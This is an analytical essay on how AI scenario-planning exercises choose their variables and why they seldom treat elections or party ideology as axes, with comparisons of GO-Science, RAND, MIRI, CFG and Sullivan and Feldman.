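# Why technical AI scenario exercises leave out electoral and ideological variables

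## How scenario exercises are built and where politics could enter

A scenario exercise is a structured set of possible futures, written down or played as a game, that an organisation uses to compare strategies. The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military took up the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026). Governments, think tanks and research groups now build scenario exercises for advanced AI. Most vary how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make safe and which company or country is ahead. Few vary who wins elections or what the governing parties believe, although either can change what a government does about AI. Political variables can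 drop out at several stages of building an exercise, for different reasons at each stage.

A forecaster commits to a value or a probability, such as 2% economic growth or a 60% chance that the governing party will win. A scenario planner describes several possible futures and works out how a plan would fare in all of them. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), a forecasting model can run on high, medium and low assumptions but keeps one fixed view of how the overall system works, so it becomes less reliable over the longer term. The economist Pierre Wack, who headed the division behind Shell's scenarios from 1971 to 1981, thought this weakness did the most damage when forecasts mattered most. In *Scenarios* (1985), he gives the example of five prominent forecasters whose median estimate in the summer of 1981 was that the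 US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, a year in which it shrank by 1.8%.

Scenario planners often decline to attach probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considered giving likelihoods for its AI scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions leading there. The research group Convergence Analysis treats forecasts and scenarios as complements. A strategy that works in every scenario needs no forecast, but most strategies work only in some, so choosing one requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

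### An institute and its budget

Suppose a country has a national AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the legislature votes on its budget every year. The governing party founded the institute. The main opposition party thinks it holds back industry and has promised to halve its budget. An election is due in two years. The institute's director can either build a computing centre and hire permanent staff, or rent computing power and hire on short contracts. The first plan becomes worthwhile only after five or six years. The second costs more per test but can be scaled back without much waste.

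Real public bodies have been in a similar position. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose strategies had long followed presidents' shifting priorities for human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, which would span five presidential elections. The planners wrote three futures, each with a different role for the centre: managing programmes, excelling at operations, or linking NASA with commercial and international partners. The centre's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, when many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, but they later adopted much of the partnership idea.

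### From the question to the test

A scenario exercise begins with a question and a horizon, the period it covers. GO-Science advises planners to look "beyond the next election", to ten or twenty years or more, and sets five years as the minimum for a scenario. The question also determines whose decision the exercise serves. This matters because, as Convergence Analysis observes, one actor may be able to change something that another must treat as fixed. The institute's director has to take the election result as given, like the price of chips, while a political party is trying to win the election.

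A government office that plans for ministers wants to use its scenarios to test the ministers' own policies. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) is therefore written "policy off", with no new interventions by the UK government, and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does the same. This rule keeps new British AI policy out of the scenarios but doesn't settle whether they should vary who governs the United States.

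Next the planners list driving forces, usually with a checklist so that they do not forget a whole field. PESTLE stands for political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental; STEEPV leaves out the legal heading and adds values. Election results and party beliefs therefore have a place on the standard forms, but they fit a little awkwardly. GO-Science defines a driver as a trend and asks for wording that includes the direction of change, such as sustained economic growth in China, whereas an election gives one result on one day. A workshop that takes the instruction literally will probably list "falling trust in politicians" and leave out the election itself.

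Participants then map every driver by how much it matters to the question and how certain its outcome is. Important drivers whose outcome is certain call for action now, important but uncertain ones become material for the scenarios, and the rest go on a watch list or are dropped.

This map is based on Wack's distinction between predetermined elements and critical uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad in three or four, and Benares two days after that. Planners can predict this because the rain has already fallen. A critical uncertainty is just as important, but its outcome is open. Planners include the predetermined elements in every scenario and vary the critical uncertainties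 between scenarios.

An election falls on both sides of that line. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* counts scheduled events among the predetermined outcomes, and on that reading the date of the vote belongs in every story about the institute, while the winner is a critical uncertainty. (Where a prime minister can call an early election, even the date is partly open.)

In much of his own work, Wack moved political questions from the uncertain side to the predetermined one. His team inferred what each oil-producing country would do from its reserves and its ability to spend the revenue. Iran's reserves would start to fall after about five years, so Iran would turn from expanding output to raising prices. Wack attributed this to national interest and held that anyone in Iran's place would do the same. This reasoning helped Shell anticipate the 1973 oil crisis, but it holds only where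 any government in the same position would act the same way. In the institute's country, the two parties draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about AI.

The planners then choose axes from the critical uncertainties, of which there should ideally be ten or more. Axes are the variables whose values define each scenario. Each runs between two extreme outcomes, and they should be independent of one another. In its exercise on how British society might reach net zero emissions, GO-Science set economic growth and technical progress against social cohesion and trust in institutions, so an official body can use an axis that comes close to politics. The independence requirement rules out many candidates. CFG began with 25 parameters and kept nine, discarding those it judged too far upstream or downstream in the causal chain. It cut the 2024 US presidential election, which was on the initial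 list, as too far upstream.

With the axes chosen, participants describe the world in each future, give the futures names that don't reveal a favourite, and write them up. Finally, to test the policy options, the facilitator draws a table with the options down the side and the scenarios across the top. Each cell records whether the option is robust, needs modification, or is redundant in that scenario. Groups may not change a scenario to make an option they like work.

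The institute's choice of axes can decide in advance whether the computing centre looks robust. Suppose the director's planners pick the speed of AI progress and alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make an advanced AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The centre may well look robust in all four futures, since each contains models that need testing. If the planners replace alignment difficulty with the election result, the centre is half-built and short of money in two of the four futures.

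### Four formats

The steps above lead to a **two-by-two grid**, in which two axes define four futures. One of the first in business, made by Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company around 1970, had a political axis. It represented whether the French oil regime, which favoured national companies, would have to open up under European Community policy. The other axis was whether the supply of natural gas would be large or small. The grid was little help in making decisions, and Wack concluded that merely combining obvious uncertainties produces obvious and conflicting strategies. That complaint applies to the gas axis as much as to the political one, so the example shows only that a grid can include a political variable.

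**Morphological analysis** handles more variables than a grid. Planners list the possible outcomes of each variable, form every combination, and rule out combinations whose outcomes could not occur together. For its first AI scenarios, GO-Science started from five critical uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Checking which outcomes were compatible left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. CFG treated its nine parameters as yes-or-no questions and reduced the resulting 512 combinations to about ten stories.

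When scenario builders discard combinations of parameters, their beliefs about how governments behave can shape the result without being a parameter. CFG discarded every combination with an escalating US–China race but no automation of AI research, because it judged that AI would probably not become a national security priority without that automation. Someone who expects a government to start a race for ideological reasons would have kept some of those combinations. The published scenarios may also look simpler than the work behind them. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents its core scenarios by only two variables, the speed of progress and how far development is concentrated in one actor.

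A **single branching narrative** follows one detailed timeline, often year by year, and may split at a decisive moment into different endings. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, written in 2021, is an early AI example with one timeline and no split. A dated story about a democracy includes election days, so readers will notice if the author doesn't mention them. They wouldn't notice the same omission in a grid that describes only an end state.

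In a **role-play game**, people play governments, companies or other groups and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. GO-Science suggests giving participants roles far from their own jobs, so that officials play businesses and businesses play charities. Wargaming is a more elaborate version, widely used in defence. Politics enters a game through its roles and rules. If one player is "the United States", with no opposition player and no way to lose office, the government cannot change hands during the game.

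### Which political variables are at issue

An **electoral variable** concerns who holds office, which party controls the legislature, and when that can change. An **ideological variable** concerns what parties, factions or leaders believe about regulation, state power, technology and foreign rivals. The two often change together, but either can change without the other. A new party may take power and keep the institute's budget as it was, and a governing party may turn against the institute between elections.

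Several neighbouring variables are political in the ordinary sense, and many exercises include them:

- *Geopolitics* is about relations between states. The 2026 scenarios from GO-Science have global cooperation among their six critical uncertainties, and it can run from one extreme to the other without any party winning or losing.
- *State capacity* is what a government is able to carry out with its staff, expertise, legal powers and money.
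- *Political will* is how much cost a government will bear for AI safety, whatever its party.

CFG considered a parameter for public backlash, in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress. Such backlash becomes an electoral variable only once it changes who holds office.

Shell's 1973 work contains a borderline case. Wack's team sorted governments by whether they would meet an oil shock with market forces or state direction, a clearly ideological distinction. But the team gave each country a fixed leaning, expecting West Germany to favour the market and France the state, so the scheme could not represent a French government that favoured the market.

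### Five ways to treat a variable

Exercises differ in how much work a variable does in their structure. A scale of five steps, from most to least, makes them comparable.

| Step | Treatment of the variable | In the institute's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | Its values define the scenarios | Two futures have a government that supports the institute, two have one that opposes it |
| Branch point | One story splits on it, and the authors follow each continuation | The story runs to election night and then divides |
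| Event in the story | It changes, but the authors work out no alternative | The opposition wins in year two and halves the budget |
| Held fixed | The authors state one value and keep it throughout | A note states that the present government stays in office |
| Absent | Nobody mentions it | The budget arrives each year without comment |

Electoral and ideological variables need to be classified separately. If two of the institute's futures have a hostile government but the planners never say how it came to power, ideology counts as an axis and elections count as absent. Games need a slightly different rule because each session follows only one course. If a game's rules allow a vote to remove the president, that vote counts as a branch point, even if the president stays in office in that session.

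Whether politics is "held fixed" or "absent", the plan is tested against only one government. But holding it fixed states the assumption, so a colleague can object to it. A low step is not necessarily a fault. If the director wanted a plan for only the next eighteen months and the election was still two years away, the only political content the exercise would need is a note that the present government stays in office.

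## How much politics published AI exercises contain

Published AI exercises contain a good deal of politics, most of it between states. Of seven prominent exercises, six use relations between governments to help define their scenarios. Two include elections in their stories. None uses the winner of an election to define its scenarios, and at most one uses a government's beliefs, depending on whether a policy of light regulation counts as a belief.

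### The British government's two sets

GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly, for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts for the scenarios and a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. It researched that paper between April and September. Its full "policy off" set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), came out only in April 2025.

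The office used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties, which it grouped under five headings: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people and businesses use it, and the geopolitical context. On the geopolitical axis, countries either share resources and align their regulations, or withhold resources and regulate differently amid more conflict. None of the 27 is about who will govern a country or what a party thinks about AI. The closest are public sentiment, public involvement in shaping how AI is used, and international cooperation.

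The evidence for the geopolitical axis nevertheless includes an electoral variable. GO-Science notes there that the United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, and asks whether cooperation on climate might carry over to AI. It doesn't mention that the presidency passed in between from Donald Trump, who took the country out, to Joe Biden, who brought it back in. Classifying this only as a change in "global cooperation" leaves out the fact that an election reversed the withdrawal.

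Each narrative describes the wider context in 2030 under social, economic, technological and environmental headings. These are four of the six headings in STEEPV, a standard checklist, and the missing two are political and values. The separate passages on geopolitics deal with relations between countries, though the office may have thought they covered the political heading.

Each narrative also begins with turning points in 2025. *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which open-source developers release powerful agents that are hard to control, starts from a shortage of advanced chips. *AI Disrupts the Workforce* starts from a shortage of data centres and stubborn inflation, and *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* from a breakthrough in model design. One of the larger changes in the real 2025 was a new administration in Washington. GO-Science acknowledges in its 2026 update that American policy has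 moved from putting safety first to a less regulated, "growth-first" approach. It cites White House documents from 2023 and 2025, issued under presidents of different parties, but presents the shift as part of a new geopolitical landscape.

The first set does include domestic conflict. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, companies replace staff with narrow but capable systems, unemployment and poverty rise, and people protest and strike, but no political party takes up their cause. Elections appear in the chapter on evidence, where GO-Science expects people to use AI to interfere with them and asks how this will affect trust in institutions. The chapter treats elections as targets, like a hospital's computer network, and their results have no effect on AI.

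The 2026 set goes further. GO-Science, working with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, kept the original five axes with some adjustments and added a separate sixth axis for job losses. It then wrote five new narratives, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In two of them, populist parties campaign against the use of AI. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 and AI does less damage than people expected. In *Transformation Economy*, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee, unemployment reaches recession levels and AI becomes "the decisive political issue".

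Neither narrative describes the campaigns' effect on government. GO-Science discusses them under the heading of adoption, and in *Slow Burn* public opposition makes some organisations more reluctant to use AI. An anti-AI party in office could tax automation, ban some uses or cancel public contracts, but no such party takes office in either narrative. In *Slow Burn*, hostile states also deploy AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters before recent elections. *Slow Burn* reports that this eroded trust in democracy but does not give the election results.

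The policy-off rule explains part of this. The large job losses in *Transformation Economy* start in 2029, and the House of Commons elected in July 2024 can sit only until that summer, so Britain must hold a general election before or near the start of the crisis. Naming the winner would have meant guessing at British policy. But the rule doesn't apply to the US presidential election of November 2028. In the same scenario, two American companies supply the leading systems, the US government has ways to steer them, and some countries' access depends on their geopolitical alignment, so a British official using the scenario would want to know whether the US administration was friendly to Britain.

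GO-Science describes its approach as a deliberately "techno-political framing". It says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, but that government intervention is out of scope.

### Eight futures from RAND

RAND's scenarios contain less electoral politics than GO-Science's second set, even though RAND, unlike a government office, has no constitutional reason to keep quiet about future ministers. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and combines two axes to produce eight scenarios. The first axis is centralisation, meaning whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads. The second is the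 geopolitical outcome, which has four possibilities: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, disempowers both, or never arrives because its development halts.

The second axis is unusual because it describes an outcome, whereas most exercises vary causes and let the consequences follow. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes influence each other, and that political decisions help to set the first, centralisation. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, can determine whether the world has few or many clusters of computing power. Centralisation therefore depends partly on policy, and policy depends on who makes it, but the exercise doesn't trace causes back further than the policy.

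The way the team chose its scenarios made it less likely to include elections. It looked for the most consequential outcomes, including improbable ones, reasonably judging that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves planning. An ordinary change of government is quite likely, but by itself it looks minor beside a war over Taiwan or a takeover by machines. A search for extreme outcomes will therefore tend to miss it, even though it can change the odds of either.

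Party politics could also have come up in the interviews. Pavel and colleagues spoke to 26 people, including AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The interviewees discussed what might lead to each of a prepared set of futures: a well-governed "New Renaissance", a halt to AGI, and three failures of governance, in which AGI itself dominates, one country or coalition seizes control of it, or non-state groups use it to create disorder. Interviewees who thought elections would be decisive could have said so, but they were given no prompt to, since every future concerned states, machines or armed groups.

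The finished scenarios do contain large decisions by the US government. In *The New '90s*, the government takes direct control of AI development for a technical reason. AI has turned out to be much better at finding weaknesses in computer security than at fixing them, so letting it spread would be dangerous. The president's view of state control over industry plays no part in the decision. If a free-market administration would leave AI with the companies despite this danger, or an interventionist one would take control without it, then the scenario leaves out an ideological variable that affects the outcome.

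The scenario *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* depends on several policies. Washington restricts access to chips and agrees on a common approach with European regulators, and it must continue to attract foreign talent to keep its lead. Pavel and colleagues follow a RAND method called assumption-based planning, in which planners write down what a plan depends on so that they can watch for signs of failure. They warn that divisions among allies could undermine the scenario, but they don't list the assumption that successive presidents would want the same alliance, immigration rules and export controls.

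In *The Corked Bottle*, a serious AI accident frightens the United States and China into signing a treaty, but both continue their research secretly because neither trusts the other. The scenario treats each country as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with stable goals. This resembles Wack's reasoning about Iran, which held that anyone in that position would do the same. That reasoning is plausible for the secret research, which rivalry encourages on both sides, but weaker for the decision to sign, because American presidents have differed a good deal in their willingness to make treaties.

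Domestic politics matters most in *Authoritarian Advantage*. AGI suits centralised regimes, and China uses it to extend its influence, while disinformation, unemployment, unrest and political polarisation strain the US government. Washington turns to protectionism and loses influence abroad. This is the closest the eight scenarios come to conflict over beliefs within the United States. However, the scenario leaves out which side is in power and what the two sides disagree about, which might include the protectionism.

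### MIRI's four responses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett, 2025) comes closer to including a political variable, because its four scenarios differ in what governments choose to do. Barnett is on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects the current course of AI development to end in catastrophe. In the scenario Barnett favours, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and later use it for a coordinated halt. In the second, the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI before other countries and control AI worldwide. The third, "Light-Touch", is a world much like today's. In the fourth, "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down through sabotage and deterrence.

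"Light-Touch" in the scenario describes a policy rather than an ideology. Many politicians do believe that the state should regulate technology lightly, but a government could adopt the same policy because it believes in free markets, has given in to lobbying, or has paid no attention. After an alarming accident, the inattentive government might regulate within months, while the one that believes in free markets would probably look for reasons to keep its policy. An exercise with ideology as an axis would distinguish between these governments.

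Barnett also starts from a preferred future and works out what it would take to get there. Planners call this backcasting, and GO-Science recommends it as one use of its own scenarios. Backcasting ought to make elections more prominent, because one requirement is a government willing to sign and keep an agreement. But Barnett's call to action addresses the US national security community and AI governance specialists, not parties or voters. The tasks are to answer research questions, build the capability to halt dangerous work and prepare for international agreements.

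### Governments played by people

Role-play should be the easiest format in which to include elections, since it takes only a rule. Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI in which teams represent governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. The patterns it reports include the destabilising effect of races, agreements between states and the difficulty of making them last, the importance of cybersecurity, and tension between corporate and national interests, all of which can arise without a change of government.

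Games produce a kind of political variety that written scenarios lack. Different people play the US government in each session, and some will be more hawkish or more trusting than others, so 43 games might look a little like a series of administrations. But this variation depends on who happens to take part. Unless the organisers assign beliefs to the players, they cannot tell how much of a result comes from an administration's outlook and how much from a player's temperament. A team that plays the government until the end of the game can also sign a ten-year agreement without considering whether its successor will honour it.

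### The count

The table covers seven written exercises. It omits Intelligence Rising because facilitators can include an election in one session and leave it out of the next, so the game has no single place on the five-step scale. One of the seven is a *Foreign Affairs* essay (2026) in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman set out eight possible worlds. Another, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a single narrative with two endings.

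Each exercise gets separate ratings for elections and ideology, each based on the highest step that its scenarios reach. "Not an axis" means that the variable neither defines the scenarios nor splits the story, though a passing event may or may not involve it.

| Exercise | What defines the scenarios | Electoral variables | Ideological variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 set, to 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | Absent | Held fixed: authoritarian and democratic states keep their outlooks |
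| GO-Science, 2026 set, to 2030 with an outlook to 2040 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | Event: elections take place, no winner named | Event: populist parties turn against AI |
| Pavel and colleagues, RAND, 2025, long run | Centralisation of AGI, geopolitical outcome | Absent | Event: polarisation in the United States |
| Barnett, MIRI, 2025 | How governments respond to advanced AI | Not an axis | Borderline axis |
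| CFG, 2025 | Mainly speed of progress and concentration of development | Not an axis | Not an axis |
| Sullivan and Feldman, 2026 | Whether AI reaches superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy it, whether China is racing | Not an axis | Not an axis |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A choice between slowing down and racing on | Event: a presidential election | Not an axis |

Relations between states help define every exercise except *AI 2027*, where the rivalry with China runs through the story but does not determine how it branches. CFG's exercise includes a US–China race as a parameter, ranked below its two main variables.

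The rule sets a low bar for political content. An election counts as an event even if the scenario never gives the result, and a party's campaign counts as an ideological event even if it never affects a law. If the rule required a named winner, GO-Science's 2026 set would drop to "absent" in the electoral column. Counting regime type as ideology also lowers the bar. Describing China as authoritarian in every scenario assumes something about its leaders' beliefs but leaves out disagreements among them, which can also change policy.

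The upper steps of the scale are more reliable than the lower ones. Authors announce their axes, usually in a table or diagram, so two readers will seldom disagree about them. The choice between "absent" and "event" can depend on a single sentence deep in a long narrative, which a reader can miss. The finding that no exercise uses party control as an axis is therefore more reliable than the finding that elections occur in two.

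The sample is also small and far from random. All seven exercises are in English and come from Britain, the United States or Brussels, and two come from the same office using the same method. Several of the better-known exercises leave out elections even though they were written with quite different aims. But seven cases are too few to establish what share of all AI exercises do the same, let alone that none has ever had an electoral axis.

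Other recent work fits the pattern. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, urges governments to prepare for a full range of AI development scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The dangers it lists include attacks by rogue actors and the relative decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in Washington, thinks even geopolitics has had too little attention. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) sets aside whether and when AGI will arrive to study how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

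None of the seven exercises uses an election or a party's ideology as an axis. Barnett's scenarios come closest on ideology. CFG came closest on elections. It considered the 2024 US presidential election as a parameter but dropped it before publication.

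## Choosing axes around capabilities and alignment difficulty

Planners who start from a long list of factors have to shorten it, and they tend to drop party politics when they do. CFG published the factors it rejected, along with its reasons. In 2024, Convergence Analysis wrote a guide to choosing variables for work on existential risk from AI (human extinction and permanent disempowerment). *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) derives its eight worlds from three yes-or-no questions about AI technology and China. These exercises have different purposes, which explain much of what each one kept.

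### What the exercise is for

Convergence Analysis borrows the term "strategic parameter" from the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for a feature of the world that largely determines which interventions are necessary, workable or worth making. The definition isn't limited to technology, so an election that decides whether a country will have an AI safety law could easily qualify. But the examples Convergence Analysis describes as commonly cited are the time until transformative AI arrives, the course of its takeoff (how fast its abilities grow after it arrives) and the difficulty of alignment. Convergence Analysis adds that no single set of parameters is correct and that the right set depends on the scope of the research.

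When a scenario exercise is about existential risk, its scope is already quite technical. Convergence Analysis suggests judging each strategy against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how the world could avoid one. The threat models it reviews include malicious use, races between developers, accidents inside organisations and rogue AI. If workshop participants are considering rogue AI and rate factors by importance, difficult alignment will rank near the top because it leads directly to the catastrophe. An election leads to it less directly. For example, a new president weakens a testing rule, companies test less, and one of them releases a model that it cannot control. Each step is plausible, but participants will probably give the direct cause a higher score.

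Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Convergence Analysis uses as an example of planning with a single variable, has a similar bias built into its options. Anthropic considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe, and it works both on techniques for making systems safer and on ways to measure how safe they are. If the problem is easy, the techniques help developers build beneficial systems. If it is insoluble, the techniques' failure serves as a warning, and the measurements make that warning convincing. The value of both kinds of work depends on how hard the problem is, and a change of president would not make a technique any better. Alignment difficulty is therefore almost bound to score highest when the question is which safety work suits which kind of AI. Speed of progress comes close behind because it determines how much time there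 is for the work.

The variables a scenario exercise needs depend on the question it is meant to answer. If the director of the national safety institute in the earlier example asks which tests the scientists should develop first, the planners will want to know how quickly models are improving and whether models can hide dangerous abilities. An electoral variable matters far more if the director asks whether to build a computing centre or rent one, because the planners will then want to know who will control the budget in three years.

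So the technical axes suit many of the people who first used them, but they work less well for evaluating a political strategy. Convergence Analysis mentions strong international regulation as a theory of victory that can guide action across scenarios, unlike one that requires alignment to be easy. That is reasonable if the scenarios differ only in timelines and alignment difficulty. But governments have to pass the regulation and keep it, and if they are willing to do both in every scenario, the strategy will look more robust than it is.

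A legal question doesn't automatically produce political axes, though. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. They chose five parameters:

- which inputs matter most to AI progress
- how fast it develops
- what it can do
- how many actors have comparable systems
- whether those actors are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate

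None of the five covers how willing European officials are to bring cases against large AI companies, which surely affects enforcement. The paper's title frames the question about law with the phrase "under AI development scenarios", so the scenarios had to be about AI development.

### Upstream and downstream

CFG wrote for policymakers, so its question focused less on technology. It first tested each factor for decision relevance, meaning whether a change in the factor would alter high-stakes choices such as redirecting billions in AI investment or redrawing an international agreement. The 2024 US presidential election passed that test but failed the next one, causal independence, which was meant to keep factors from overlapping. CFG's tables list 22 of the 25 starting factors. The outcomes differed among those with the most political content.

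| Factor | CFG's definition | What CFG did with it |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | The result in November 2024 | Cut as upstream: it acts through export controls, releases of open models and the chance of a US–China race |
| Public backlash | Over 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress | Cut as upstream: it acts through pressure to stop scaling and the chance of a treaty |
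| Perceived AI consciousness | At least half of Americans think AI systems are conscious | Cut as upstream: it mostly affects the chance and details of a treaty |
| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least five percentage points | Cut as downstream: it follows from how autonomous AI becomes |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments launch large projects to win a decisive advantage | Kept |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, accept binding limits | Kept |

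Both survivors concern what governments do to or with one another. CFG cut the factors that concern what citizens believe or whom they elect.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving out upstream factors such as elections. If an election affects AI only through the core parameters, then once a scenario specifies those parameters, knowing who won gives the planner no more information about the danger. Formally, P(harm | C, E) = P(harm | C), where C is the core parameters and E is the election result. For example, a scenario in which the US and China are racing would have the same risks whichever political party started the race.

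The equation holds only if the core parameters cover every important way the election has an effect, and CFG's parameters cover some better than others. They include the US–China race and the release of powerful open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Export controls enter only indirectly, through the size of the American lead over China, and a safety institute's budget doesn't enter at all.

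Policymakers need to know how secure a treaty is, and even a complete set of routes would leave that out. A yes-or-no parameter records only whether the treaty exists, but a treaty that one president signed and the next opposes is less secure than one that both parties support. Elections also give early warning, because they come before their effects and their dates are usually known. Leaving out all the earlier causes removes many of the signs an official could use to recognize which scenario is beginning.

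CFG also did not apply causal independence strictly. It kept both automated AI research and US–China rivalry as core parameters, but ruled out the rivalry in scenarios without automated research, which implies that automated research is causally upstream of the rivalry. CFG only claimed to make the parameters as independent as possible, and dropping automated research would have been odd because it has so many effects. But an election can also have many effects, including some on the same parameters.

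Public backlash is a harder case, because the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in its background to the scenarios, expects public opinion to become "a central driver of AI policy" and of corporate strategy. It points to strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, demonstrations in Britain against live facial recognition, and a protest at OpenAI's headquarters over military work. But CFG's definition of backlash covers only a worldwide revolt. A party could win office on far less anger than CFG's 70% threshold and much milder demands than a complete shutdown, and CFG never listed that smaller shift in opinion.

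CFG's core list mentions elections once, as something that AI might damage. Under the parameter for guardrails against misuse, an incident is large-scale if it kills over a million people, does more than $100 billion of economic damage, or changes election outcomes by more than 3%. It makes sense to treat a manipulated election as a harm regardless of who wins. But the threshold implies that a few percentage points can matter a great deal, and the list has no parameter for a swing of the same size without manipulation.

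CFG had a simpler reason to leave out the 2024 election. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, so the election was decided while the work was under way. CFG says it revised its scenarios to take account of Donald Trump's re-election campaign and new Chinese models. An election that was already decided would have made a poor axis for scenarios published in 2025. But *Loss of Control*, one of CFG's endings, runs to 2032, and the listed parameters include neither of the presidential elections due by then.

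CFG presented its five core scenarios using two variables, neither of which describes politics between states. Two of the scenarios' titles, *Arms Race* and *Diplomacy*, refer to such politics, but anyone looking at the two-variable diagram has to read the stories to find out what the governments did.

### A political decision inside a technical axis

Sullivan and Feldman had room for only three variables, and they chose them for a different purpose, which was to help Washington keep its advantage over China whatever AI turns out to be. The first axis runs from superintelligence, which would far outpace humans and improve itself, to "bounded and jagged" intelligence, powerful in some areas and weak in others. The second is how easily a rival can catch up by stealing a model, imitating it or training a similar one on older hardware. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating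 on deploying existing AI.

The purpose of Sullivan and Feldman's grid also explains why it has no axis for alignment difficulty. They take loss of control seriously and discuss it in several of the worlds, and they suggest that the grid might later distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach. But their question is about national advantage, which makes the rival's behaviour more important than the difficulty of alignment. A question about existential risk reverses that order, though in both cases the less important factor still has some influence on the result.

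Two of the grid's axes are about technology, and the third is about how easily China can catch up, which depends partly on American policy. Sullivan and Feldman note that Washington can make catching up harder or easier by tightening or loosening export controls. In an interview about the essay, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan recalls that the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. He objects to the Trump administration's decision to ship some of them, which he thinks reduces America's advantage in computing power. If he is right, a change of administration moved the United States towards the "easy" end of the axis. The grid can show the new position, but it gives someone using it to anticipate the future no reason to consider elections.

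The treatment of agreements has the same gap. In World One, where superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is racing, the United States and China might agree to limit development while they build better safety systems. Sullivan and Feldman warn that such an agreement would be fragile because of mutual distrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from cheating. They don't mention that a new president might withdraw. They come nearer to domestic politics in World Seven, a contest to spread AI systems that rivals can easily copy. Success there requires American leaders who care more about the reach of American systems than about short-term profit, but there is no alternative world in which the leaders believe something else.

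Sullivan and Feldman could fairly answer that their readers are supposed to choose American policy, and that planners shouldn't treat their own decisions as uncertainties. Their main user is the National Security Council, which serves a known president. This is a good reason to leave the president out of advice that the same president will carry out. It is a weaker reason for advice that later presidents must continue, such as the long-term industrial policy that Sullivan and Feldman recommend for World Five.

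### The cost of one more axis

The practical objection to adding politics is that it multiplies the number of scenarios. With k axes and m values on each, there are mᵏ scenarios. Three yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and adding one two-valued political axis doubles that to 16. If planners also vary which party controls Congress, they have 32.

| Number of axes | Two values each | Three values each |
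|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 |

Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready to execute in every world, so doubling the worlds doubles the plans. An office that tests ten policies has to make 80 judgements with eight worlds and 160 with sixteen. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has. The exercise is also meant to help people compare strategies, and a minister can remember eight worlds with some effort, but probably not sixteen. Binary answers lose detail but keep the exercise manageable. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that more axes are possible and that China might follow a middle path, but they think two clear outcomes make planning easier.

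I find no fault with any of that as a case for having few axes.

Keeping the number of scenarios small does not determine which axes planners should use. Three axes make eight worlds whether or not one of them is political, so planners can swap an axis without adding a scenario. Wack's French grid had only two axes, and one was political. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, asks foreign policy experts about AI capabilities and the governance structures that could emerge around them, and it uses four worlds. Governance structures are not elections, but their inclusion shows that a survey with few worlds need not be purely technical.

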